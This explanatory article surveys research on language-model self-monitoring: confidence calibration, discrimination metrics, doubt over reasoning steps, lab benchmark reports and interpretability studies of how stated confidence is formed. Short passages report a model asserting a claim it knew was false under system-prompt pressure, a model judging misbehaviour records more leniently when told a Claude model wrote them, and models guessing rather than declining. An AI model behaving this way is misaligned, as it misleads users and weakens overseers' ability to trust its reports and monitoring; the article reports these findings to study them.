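# Can language models monitor their own reasoning? Stated confidence, drift over repeated steps, and what to do when doubt appears

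## What does it mean for a language model to monitor its own reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment (a token) at a time, picking each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. On hard problems, current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. When they work as agents, they also run commands, edit files and read the results over many turns. Self-monitoring is the model's assessment of whether its answer is right, whether the reasoning behind it holds, and whether its task is heading for success. This is useful because people increasingly give models work that nobody will check line by line, and a reliable signal of doubt would help them decide which parts to check.

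*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to fix a fault in a login service and produced a patch that failed. Before any code was written, a second agent running on the same model read the task and estimated a 72% chance of success. Partway through the work, the estimate rose to 78%. A reviewing agent gave the finished patch a 92% chance, and another reviewer, told to look for bugs, still gave it 85%.

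A single failure at 92% confidence is weak evidence of overconfidence, since about one in twelve forecasts at that level should fail. Checking whether confidence matches the success rate requires many attempts. Over a hundred tasks, the agents in this study were heavily overconfident. It also requires care about what "confidence" refers to.

### Judging the work and acting on the judgement

The distinction between monitoring and control comes from psychology. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of what the object level is doing. The meta-level monitors the object level by receiving information about how the task is going, and controls it by starting, continuing or stopping an activity. The paper compares monitoring and control to listening and speaking through a telephone handset.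 Control returns no information by itself, so a system needs monitoring to show whether its instructions were right.

An outside observer can find it hard to tell bad monitoring from bad control. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49%. That score could mean that they followed the instruction but misjudged what they would recall, which is bad monitoring, or that they got bored and moved on early, which is bad control.

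The same ambiguity appears with language models. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) had 20 models answer questions and then choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Five models kept nearly everything, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than nine answers in ten, although its accuracy was close to perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers much more often than right ones (a difference of 39 percentage points), but when it could ask for a hint that would halve the credit, it answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets the pattern of keeping nearly everything as monitoring without control, which may be right, but a model with no useful judgement of its answers would behave the same way.

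This is a good reason to measure the judgement separately from what the system does with it. The literature often blurs the two. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that researchers use "metacognition" for almost any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, adds that AI research has made most of its progress on detecting errors and has done very little on control, such as deciding how much effort to spend on a problem.

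Nelson and Narens also examined people's reports about their own minds for distortions, much as a specialist in optics examines a telescope. An early astronomer, by contrast, looked through the telescope and trusted the view. We should examine a model's stated confidence of "92%" for distortions too.

### When to ask, and what exactly to ask

The evidence available for a judgement depends on whether it is made before, during or after the work. In Kaddour and colleagues' design, the agent making the estimate before the work could read the code but not run or change it. Estimates during the work were made at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, based on the record up to that point. The final reviewer saw the finished patch.

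Questions asked while a model is still reasoning need the most care, because several reasonable ones have different answers. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked models after every step for the probability that the step was correct and the probability that all steps so far were correct. Neither is an estimate of whether the final answer will be correct.

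Even "will the answer be right?" can refer either to the answer the model would give now or to the one it will give when it finishes. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured the two separately in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They took a small reasoning model at 90 points where it already held a correct answer and inserted a false correction into its reasoning. The model was right 32% of the time when it had to answer at once, but it recovered and finished right 94% of the time when it could continue reasoning. Low confidence in an immediate answer and high confidence in the final one would therefore both have been accurate.

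### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest source is stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, which is the probability or rating a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. This works with any model and takes almost no extra compute.

Token-probability confidence is a score calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to each token of its answer. A variant known as P(True) shows the model a question and its proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next token. Both methods need access to probabilities that some commercial providers do not release.

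Agreement between samples can be measured from the model's text output alone. The model answers the same question many times, and the share of the most common answer serves as the confidence. This takes more compute with each added sample, and somebody has to decide what counts as the same answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" clearly match, but actions are harder to compare. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that two different database queries can return the same result, and that the same command can return different results an hour apart.

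A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, to predict, for example, whether the model's answer is right. Probes need so little compute that they can run at every step, but they require access to the model's internals.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, out of a large number of answers given 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Discrimination is a separate property that describes whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of how confident the model is overall.

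The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the distance in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages those distances, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A simpler figure, the overconfidence gap, is mean confidence minus the overall success rate.

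The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with ties counted as half a win. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

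Take ten tasks, of which a model solves four, and three ways it might report its confidence:

| Confidence on the 4 solved | Confidence on the 6 failed | ECE | Overconfidence gap | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.46 | +0.38 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Stating 80% confidence on every task is bad on every measure. Stating 40% on every task gives perfect calibration but doesn't help find the six failures. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the degenerate case, and it is why a low ECE alone doesn't show that a model can tell its successes from its failures. The model in the bottom row has the worst ECE of the three (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46), but it ranks the tasks perfectly.

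It is safer to report calibration and discrimination separately than to rely on the Brier score, which mixes them into one number. In this example, the uninformative 40% gets a better Brier score than the perfect sorting. The Brier score still has an advantage over ECE, which a model can push towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the Brier score because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

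They also differ in how easy they are to repair. An engineer with some past results can learn that the bottom row's "90%" means success and its "70%" means failure, then relabel the figures and bring its ECE down to zero. Relabelling can only turn the flat 80% into the flat 40%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found a similar effect in practice. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that here lowered confidence across all questions, brought average confidence close to average accuracy and so reduced ECE, but AUROC stayed unsatisfactory.

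Whether stated confidence needs calibration or discrimination depends on how it is used. Confidence shown to users needs calibration, because they will take 70% to mean that seven in ten such tasks succeed, and in the bottom row those tasks fail every time. Confidence used to flag probable failures for a second look needs discrimination. In the bottom row, flagging every task below 80% would catch all six failures with no false alarms, though someone would need past outcomes to choose that threshold.

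Both measures have weaknesses. ECE changes with the number of groups and tends to come out too high on small samples. AUROC can be misleadingly high for a confidence signal that only tracks answer length. If long answers are wrong more often, a model that reports lower confidence on every long answer will score above 0.5, even if its confidence reflects nothing else about the answer. Lin and colleagues consider this a particular risk for agents, because agent runs vary so much in length.

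### Error, incoherence and drift

To doubt the right things, a model would have to notice errors, incoherence and reasoning drift. An error is a step that is wrong in itself, such as 7 × 8 = 54. Incoherence means that steps contradict each other or the text stops making sense. Reasoning drift happens when a chain of reasoning leaves a valid or goal-directed course, often while each new step still fits the one before. A chain has drifted if it accepts 7 × 8 = 54 and reasons correctly from there, or if it sets out to find how many tickets a theatre has left and ends with a correct count of the tickets sold.

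The ticket example shows the drift that *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes, in which a model drops a constraint or reinterprets a quantity and its reasoning gradually moves away from the task. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) defines this problem more strictly, as reasoning that the evidence supports but that fails to address the question or establish the answer. In one variant, the model reaches the right answer in its reasoning and then submits a different one.

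Coherence is weak evidence of correctness. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), two people and a language model judged 1,000 chains of reasoning that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. They agreed on 925 and judged about three quarters of those coherent, meaning that the chain was a recognisable attempt at the question and made progress towards an answer. A monitor that responds mainly to coherence would accept most of these corrupted chains.

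A chain of reasoning can also contain a faulty step and still reach the correct answer. Theron used a stronger model to find the first faulty step in 2,017 chains that four smaller models had written for mathematics problems, and 231 of those chains, about 11%, reached the correct answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a chain valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Confidence that the chain is valid therefore differs from confidence that the answer is right, and researchers who ask a model for one but grade it as the other may find miscalibration that isn't there.

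### How much doubt should build up

Longer reasoning has more opportunities for error, and probability theory determines how much confidence should fall with each step. The chance that the whole chain is valid is the product of each step's chance of being valid given the earlier ones. A reasoner that is 98% sure of each of twenty steps, given the earlier ones, should be only about 67% sure of the whole chain (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

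Multiplying step confidences gives the chance that every step succeeds only if each confidence is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step task that depends on a single coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is a calibrated confidence for each, and multiplying gives 25%. But if both steps succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. The separate confidences are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies. In the household simulation ALFWorld, where Lin and colleagues could check every step, multiplying the separate success rates gave too low an estimate beyond the first few steps. The product will also underestimate the chance of a correct final result when an agent can go back and repair a mistake.

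Confidence decay is a fall in confidence over steps or rounds. The arithmetic shows that some decay is correct, depending on what the confidence is about. Confidence that every step so far is valid should fall, on average, from 98% after the first step to 67% after the twentieth. A forecast of the final outcome should show no such trend. If the answer is right exactly when the chain is valid, that forecast should start at 67% and stay there on average, because it already allows for the steps to come. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that an accurate forecast of a final result is a martingale, a quantity whose next change nobody can predict from what is already known. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to test rationality, counting predictable changes of belief against the reasoner. If a model's confidence in its final answer falls steadily in run after run, its initial confidence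 was too high.

To be useful, confidence must fall more steeply in the attempts that go on to fail, as well as falling by the right amount on average. Two monitors could both average 67% after the twentieth step, one by ignoring the content and giving 67% to every chain, the other by detecting bad steps and giving nearly 100% to valid chains and nearly zero to broken ones. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps decide which chains to stop. The evidence so far is discouraging. Theron's models hardly compounded their doubt, giving almost the same figure for the whole chain as for the latest step. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied mostly did lose confidence as they worked, but by about as much when they were succeeding as when they were failing.

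## How accurate are the confidence figures that models state about their answers?

When a language model answers a factual question and then states its confidence, the figure is usually too high but still somewhat informative. Answers given with 95% confidence tend to be right less than 95% of the time, but more often than answers given with 70% confidence. How informative the figure is depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and, more than one might expect, how the model is asked for it.

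### Early results, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured confidence using token probabilities. They gave Anthropic's largest models of the time multiple-choice questions in a standard lettered format, and the probabilities the models assigned to the letters closely matched how often those answers were correct. Calibration got worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above". They also proposed P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, which worked better when the model first saw several other answers it had sampled for the same question.

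Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers. The training questions were arithmetic, and the target confidence for each was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. The stated figures remained moderately well calibrated on types of question not used in training. A model can learn to match such targets largely by recognising which types of question are hard, without checking each answer.

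Developers then began training chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which makes token probabilities a worse guide to whether an answer is correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gives an ECE of 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before this training and 0.074 after it. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues suggested asking models to state their confidence instead. The figures that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude wrote out were generally better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the ECE.

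*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) reported less encouraging results. The models tested were overconfident and mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. In one comparison, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than chance, compared with 0.605 for methods that used token probabilities.

These two findings conflict less than they seem to. If a model's stated confidence is mostly between 80% and 100%, it will look well calibrated on questions the model gets right 80% to 100% of the time, but it can still be nearly useless for identifying the wrong answers.

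### Stated figures, token probabilities and repeated sampling

Wei and colleagues (2024) tested stated confidence and sample agreement on the same questions, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that they had deliberately made hard for the models of the day. None of the models they tested got half of them right. Stated confidence rose with accuracy but was well above it. The researchers measured sample agreement by asking each question 100 times, and for the reasoning model o1-preview it roughly matched accuracy.

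*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) compared sampling with token-based scores. Its method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Across 30 pairings of model and dataset, the method's AUROC averaged 0.79, against 0.70 for P(True). A version that counted every different wording as a different answer scored 0.69, so most of the gain came from the grouping. The models were small and from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

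The methods differ far more in the computation they need than in their scores. The model produces token probabilities along with the answer, and P(True) needs one short further query. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens per answer, adding a confidence percentage takes perhaps ten more tokens, while drawing nine more samples takes 45,000. Sampling is hard to justify on every question for a chatbot with millions of users, but it may be worthwhile for medical or legal questions, where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

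Sampling also misses some errors, because it detects only the questions on which a model's answers vary, and a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will repeat it every time. Simhi and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found such high-certainty errors consistently across models and tasks. None of these methods will flag an error that the model repeats across samples, assigns a high probability and states with high confidence.

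### What changes the figure when the knowledge stays the same

The confidence a model states also depends on its habits in writing numbers. Dai (2026), as summarised by Cacioli, found that asking for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 substantially changed how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. This was because models using the 0 to 100 scale mostly give a few round numbers, and answers with the same number can't be ranked against each other.

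A model that states only a few distinct confidence values can get a lower AUROC than its information allows. Suppose a model gives five right answers and five wrong ones, and has enough information to rank every right answer above every wrong one, which would give an AUROC of 1.0. It states 100% confidence for one right answer, 95% for the other four and for three of the wrong ones, and 80% for the other two wrong ones. Of the 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, 13 are in the correct order and 12 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC falls to 0.76.

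The wording of a request also affects the answer. Tian and colleagues found that asking for several candidate answers, each with its own probability, often improved calibration. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer became more sensible when they showed it its other samples. Asking a model to look for mistakes can lower the figure, as it did when Kaddour and colleagues had agents review the failed login patch. Who supposedly wrote the material can matter too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored identical records of misbehaviour more leniently, though by only 0.1 points out of 10, when told that a Claude model had produced them.

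A model can be asked for its confidence before it answers, after the answer in the same reply, or in a separate follow-up question. A figure given before the answer is a forecast of how well the model will do on the question, while one given after it in the same reply is a judgement on an answer the model has just committed to. A follow-up question lets the model reconsider, but may also suggest to it that something is wrong. Tian and colleagues tried asking in the same reply and asking afterwards, and neither was best for every model and dataset.

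So a stated confidence of 90% has no fixed meaning, even for a single model. Anyone who sends low-confidence answers to a human checker has to set the threshold using the exact prompt and scale of the finished system, and should expect to reset it when either changes.

### Asking models to keep or withdraw an answer

One way to avoid the habits that come with percentages is to ask for a decision, as Cacioli did with the choice to keep or withdraw an answer in the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery. The battery has 524 items in six tasks. In five of them, the model answers a two-way question, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger, makes that choice and says whether it would bet on its answer. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

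withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that withdraws answers at random, or never withdraws any, scores zero. The measure is closer to discrimination than to calibration.

Eight models averaged 15 percentage points or more over the five tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 31.6. GPT-5.4 had 27.9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −1.0. The battery also contained six trick items designed so that a superficial reading would lead to the wrong answer. Of the 20 models, 17 got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one.

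The averages hide large differences between tasks. Sonnet's delta was 8.3 points on a task about learning invented categories and 93.0 on one about comparing magnitudes. Cacioli takes such spreads as a sign that self-monitoring depends on the domain, as it partly does in people. That may be so, but the 93.0 is based on only two errors, since Sonnet scored 97.7% on the 88 magnitude items. A delta of 93.0 results from withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones. If the average gives the five tasks equal weight, leaving this one out lowers Sonnet's average delta from 39 to 26. Similarly, GLM-5's delta of 59.1 on a social reasoning task is based on only five mistakes. DeepSeek R1 made no mistakes on four of the tasks, so its withdraw delta can't be calculated for those.

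Each model also saw each item only once. Cacioli's labels for the models are fragile, since moving his cut-offs by five percentage points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20. The battery gives good evidence that models differ widely in whether they withdraw wrong answers, but much weaker evidence about which of two models with similar scores is better at judging itself.

### What the laboratories report about current models

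Developers publish more about how often their models are wrong than about how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy. Their usual tests of factual knowledge sort answers into right, wrong and declined. Models don't give a percentage for their confidence in these tests, so the only sign of it is whether they chose to answer.

Whether a model answers or declines when unsure can make a large difference to how often it is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compared two of the company's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher. OpenAI concluded that such leaderboards encourage guessing. The Decoder reported that the company proposed tests that penalise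 wrong answers and ask models to respond only above a certain confidence.

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns nothing. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above k / (1 + k). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of nine points, only when it is more than 90% sure.

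AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall across 41 topics without web access, uses the one-point penalty for wrong answers. Anthropic reported a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The score alone is weak evidence of how well the model judges its own answers, because it could come from getting 57% right and declining the rest, or from getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong without declining any.

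Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than the previous model, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was about the same or slightly lower, so overall the additional answers were right only about half the time. Under AA-Omniscience's scoring, those right and wrong answers roughly cancel out, but the change is bad for any user who loses more from a wrong answer than from "I don't know".

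Hallucination rankings can also mislead, because a model that gives fewer wrong answers can rank lower. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first among the models tested on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for "non-hallucination rate", which is, of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the share it declines to answer. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8 has answered wrongly on 60% of the questions it didn't get right. One that gets 40 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 36 has done so on only 40%, so it ranks higher despite giving twice as many wrong answers. Fable 5's 15th place suggests that it guesses a lot when it doesn't know, but doesn't show that its users see more false answers than users of the 14 models above it.

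OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes its test questions from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. This selection probably favours Astra, because the conversations were chosen for mistakes made by earlier models and not for those typical of Astra. The test also doesn't record how confident either model was, so the drop in errors doesn't show how well calibrated they are.

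Anthropic reported an informal finding about self-assessment in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Scientists worked with the model on demanding research scenarios, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. This finding rests on expert judgment, and nobody compared stated probabilities with outcomes. Assessing novelty matters more as models take on research, but there are no established answers to check those assessments against.

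A model sometimes makes a statement that it knows is false. Anthropic also ran MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. For example, when asked in a system prompt to claim that the moon landing was faked, it recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false but complied because it considered the request low in harm. Better self-monitoring would not have prevented such falsehoods, because the model had already recognised them.

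### Are stronger models better judges, or only right more often?

Stronger models often have lower calibration errors, but a model's calibration error can fall without the model getting any better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.80 on a test where it gets 10% right, 0.30 where it gets 60% right, and zero where it gets 90% right. The ECE falls only because accuracy gets closer to 90%. The AUROC is 0.5 on all three tests, because the stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

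On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, models state their confidence in each answer. When the test appeared in early 2025, leading models got about a tenth of the questions right or fewer and had calibration errors above 70%. If a model kept stating the same high confidence but answered more questions correctly, its calibration error would fall sharply. Wei and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on SimpleQA, but those models also got more answers right, which could explain the improvement.

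Psychologists have a measure designed to remove this effect. As Liu and colleagues explain, it divides meta-d′, which measures how well someone's confidence separates right responses from wrong ones, by d′, which measures how well they perform the task itself. The result, called the M-ratio, compares their self-assessment with what their ability would predict. In an earlier study, Cacioli applied it to four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters over 224,000 question-answering trials, using token probabilities. The ranking by M-ratio was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy, though with only four models this would happen by chance once in 24 times.

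Accuracy and self-assessment appear roughly unrelated in the battery, although Cacioli sees the same reversal there and describes the two rankings as largely inverted. Accuracy and withdraw delta correlated at 0.16 across the 20 models, whereas a real inversion would have produced a clearly negative correlation. Haiku 4.5 fits his description, ranking 13th in accuracy and second in self-assessment, but GPT-5.4 nano was near the bottom of both lists.

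A model's size doesn't reliably predict its withdraw delta either. On the battery's metacognition task, the delta rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family, from 17.1 points for the smallest model to 27.7 for the largest. It stayed at about 17 or 18 for Google's Gemma models and fell from 30.1 to 11.2 for Alibaba's Qwen models. But the largest Qwen model is specialized for programming, so something other than size may explain its low score. It also had the highest delta of the three Qwen models when averaged over five tasks. Cacioli suspects that differences in training after the initial stage, such as how it rewards confident answers, may account for these patterns, but says his data can't show this.

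Researchers also disagree about how well models can assess themselves. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found behaviour resembling real self-assessment and several others that concluded models are still far from giving useful confidence judgements. Some of this disagreement probably arises because the studies measured different things and used questions of different difficulty.

The accuracy of stated confidence will be harder to measure as models make fewer mistakes. A model that is right 98% of the time makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 questions, and an AUROC of 0.75 calculated from so few mistakes has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. To tell whether a model's confidence figures distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, and not just that it makes few mistakes, researchers will need either very large tests or questions hard enough that the model still fails often.

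## What does a stated confidence report, and do internal signals know more?

When a model writes "90%" after an answer, the figure could reflect at least four things. It could be the model's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, which is how most readers will take it. It could reflect fluency, with the model stating high confidence when it gave high probabilities to the words of its answer. It could imitate how people express certainty, which Xiong and colleagues suggested as a reason for the overconfidence they found. Or it could reflect commitment, meaning how ready the model is to stand by what it has said.

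These accounts lead to different predictions. If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it is a readout of fluency, it should add no information beyond the token probabilities. If it is an imitated figure, it should depend mostly on the wording of the request and the kind of question. If it is a report of commitment, it should predict what the model does with its answer next better than it predicts whether the answer is right. More than one account can be partly true. The effects of scale and wording described earlier suggest some imitation, but they don't explain why one answer gets a higher stated confidence than another under the same prompt.

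### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used a design from animal research to test whether a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. In the original experiments, a rodent judged which of two odours was stronger in a mixture, then chose whether to wait for a reward or give up and start again. In Kumaran's version, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, either by picking one of ten labelled classes or by giving a number from 0 to 100. The prompt offered it a choice only after this rating. The model could commit to the answer, which would go to an imaginary user, or abstain, in which case the user would see "I don't know".

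Kumaran could therefore check each rating against whether the answer was right and whether the model later committed to it. Kumaran could also run the same check on confidence computed from the probabilities the model had given to the answer letters. Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) answered a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and a set of ten-option science questions from MMLU-Pro, without step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy ranged from 29% to 65%, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

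Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the class-based ratings and 0.51 to 0.68 for the numerical ones. But the ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness. For the class-based ratings, the AUROC for the decision was higher by a median of 0.13. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

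A rating may predict a model's decision to abstain better than it predicts correctness, but that gap may not be evidence of commitment. Suppose the rating is only a poor estimate of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.6, and the model abstains whenever the rating is below 70%. The rating then predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1.0, a gap of 0.4, simply because the decision is the rating with a threshold applied.

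To deal with this, Kumaran predicted each rating from the token probabilities and kept the remainder, the amount by which the actual rating was above or below the prediction. If the ratings contained further evidence of correctness, right answers should tend to have higher remainders. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from the token probabilities whatever they shared with the ratings.

| | Class-based ratings | Token probabilities |
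|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness (range) | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness (median) | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Remainder: AUROC for correctness (median) | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Remainder: AUROC for the decision (median) | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The remaining part of the ratings still predicted the decision in all eight pairings of model and question set, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. The remaining part of the token probabilities predicted both.

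This is good evidence that the ratings add almost nothing to the token probabilities as a guide to correctness, but weaker evidence that they report commitment. Kumaran assumes that if a rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the noise would predict neither correctness nor the model's later decision. That holds only if the noise arises when the model writes the rating and doesn't affect the decision. A model that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one may rate it highly and later commit to it for the same bad reason. The part of the rating that the token probabilities don't explain would then predict the decision but not correctness, even though the rating was still an estimate of correctness, if a bad one. Kumaran accepts that such an estimate can still count as confidence. Either way, the ratings barely help someone who already has the token probabilities decide which answers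 to trust.

The results were more mixed for four models that reason before answering, among them Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think. The ratings again predicted the decision better than correctness, in 15 of 16 pairings of model and question set and by a median of 0.16. But token probabilities lost their advantage, and the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven pairings where Kumaran could compare the two. This is probably because the model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the answer letter, so the letter gets a probability close to one whether it is right or wrong. This also weakens the test with remainders, which relies on token probabilities being a good measure of the evidence for an answer. Since most leading models now reason before answering, their stated ratings may be the best easily obtained signal, even though they predict the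 decision better than correctness.

### How a model arrives at its rating

A language model processes text through a series of layers, computing a set of activations for each token at each layer. These activations can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used this fact to find out when a model forms its confidence rating. In the prompt, a line break came between the answer and the later request for a rating, so the activations at the line break couldn't reflect the request. If a model works out its confidence only when asked, changing those activations should not affect the rating.

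It did make a difference, in several experiments on Gemma 3 27B:

- **Steering.** The researchers took the average difference in activations between answers with high and low ratings, and added it at the line break. This raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, the same procedure worked best later, in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break it did nothing.
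- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which left the model with no answer to assess, and its rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the rating.
- **Swapping.** They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged.
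- **Blocking.** With a shorter prompt, they stopped the last token from reading the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. When they stopped it from reading the line break, about 21% changed.

The order of the layers suggests that the model assesses the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at the next token, a line break, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. Similar tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and on a reasoning model, Magistral Small, also pointed to storage at that token. Kumaran and colleagues call this the dominant route, but it can't be the only one, since most ratings survived when they blocked access to the line break.

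The same experiments count against fluency as the main explanation. The activations just before the answer produce its first token, so a readout of fluency should depend on them, but steering them had no effect on the rating. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activations at the line break explained up to 38%. The researchers interpret this as a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question, but the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

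Kumaran's later study examined what the stored state contains. Probes trained on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later commit or abstain, although the prompt had not yet mentioned that choice. Probes for correctness reached only 0.66. Some gap is expected, because the same model reads the answer and makes the decision, whereas correctness also depends on facts the model may lack. But the two probes relied on almost entirely unrelated directions in activation space, which would not happen if the decision simply followed from an accurate estimate of correctness.

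Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along the part of the rating's direction not shared with token probabilities. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. The part specific to token probabilities also affected abstention, in line with earlier causal evidence that models use confidence to decide whether to answer.

### Components that inflate the rating

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that raise stated confidence. They collected wrong answers and replaced each with the correct one, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases the model became much less confident after the swap. They traced which connections inside the network accounted for that drop.

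Removing fewer than 1% of the connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' internal preference for high ratings over low ones. These connections were mostly in the middle and later layers, and much the same components appeared on three sets of questions.

In a control experiment, Qwen's own answers were replaced with others. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect", though he was a politician. Replacing "architect" with "politician" reduced the internal preference for high ratings. Across such questions, plausible wrong answers like "priest" had nearly the same effect, and so did irrelevant ones like "board game". These components seem to raise confidence in the answer the model itself gave, whether or not it is true, which fits the commitment account well.

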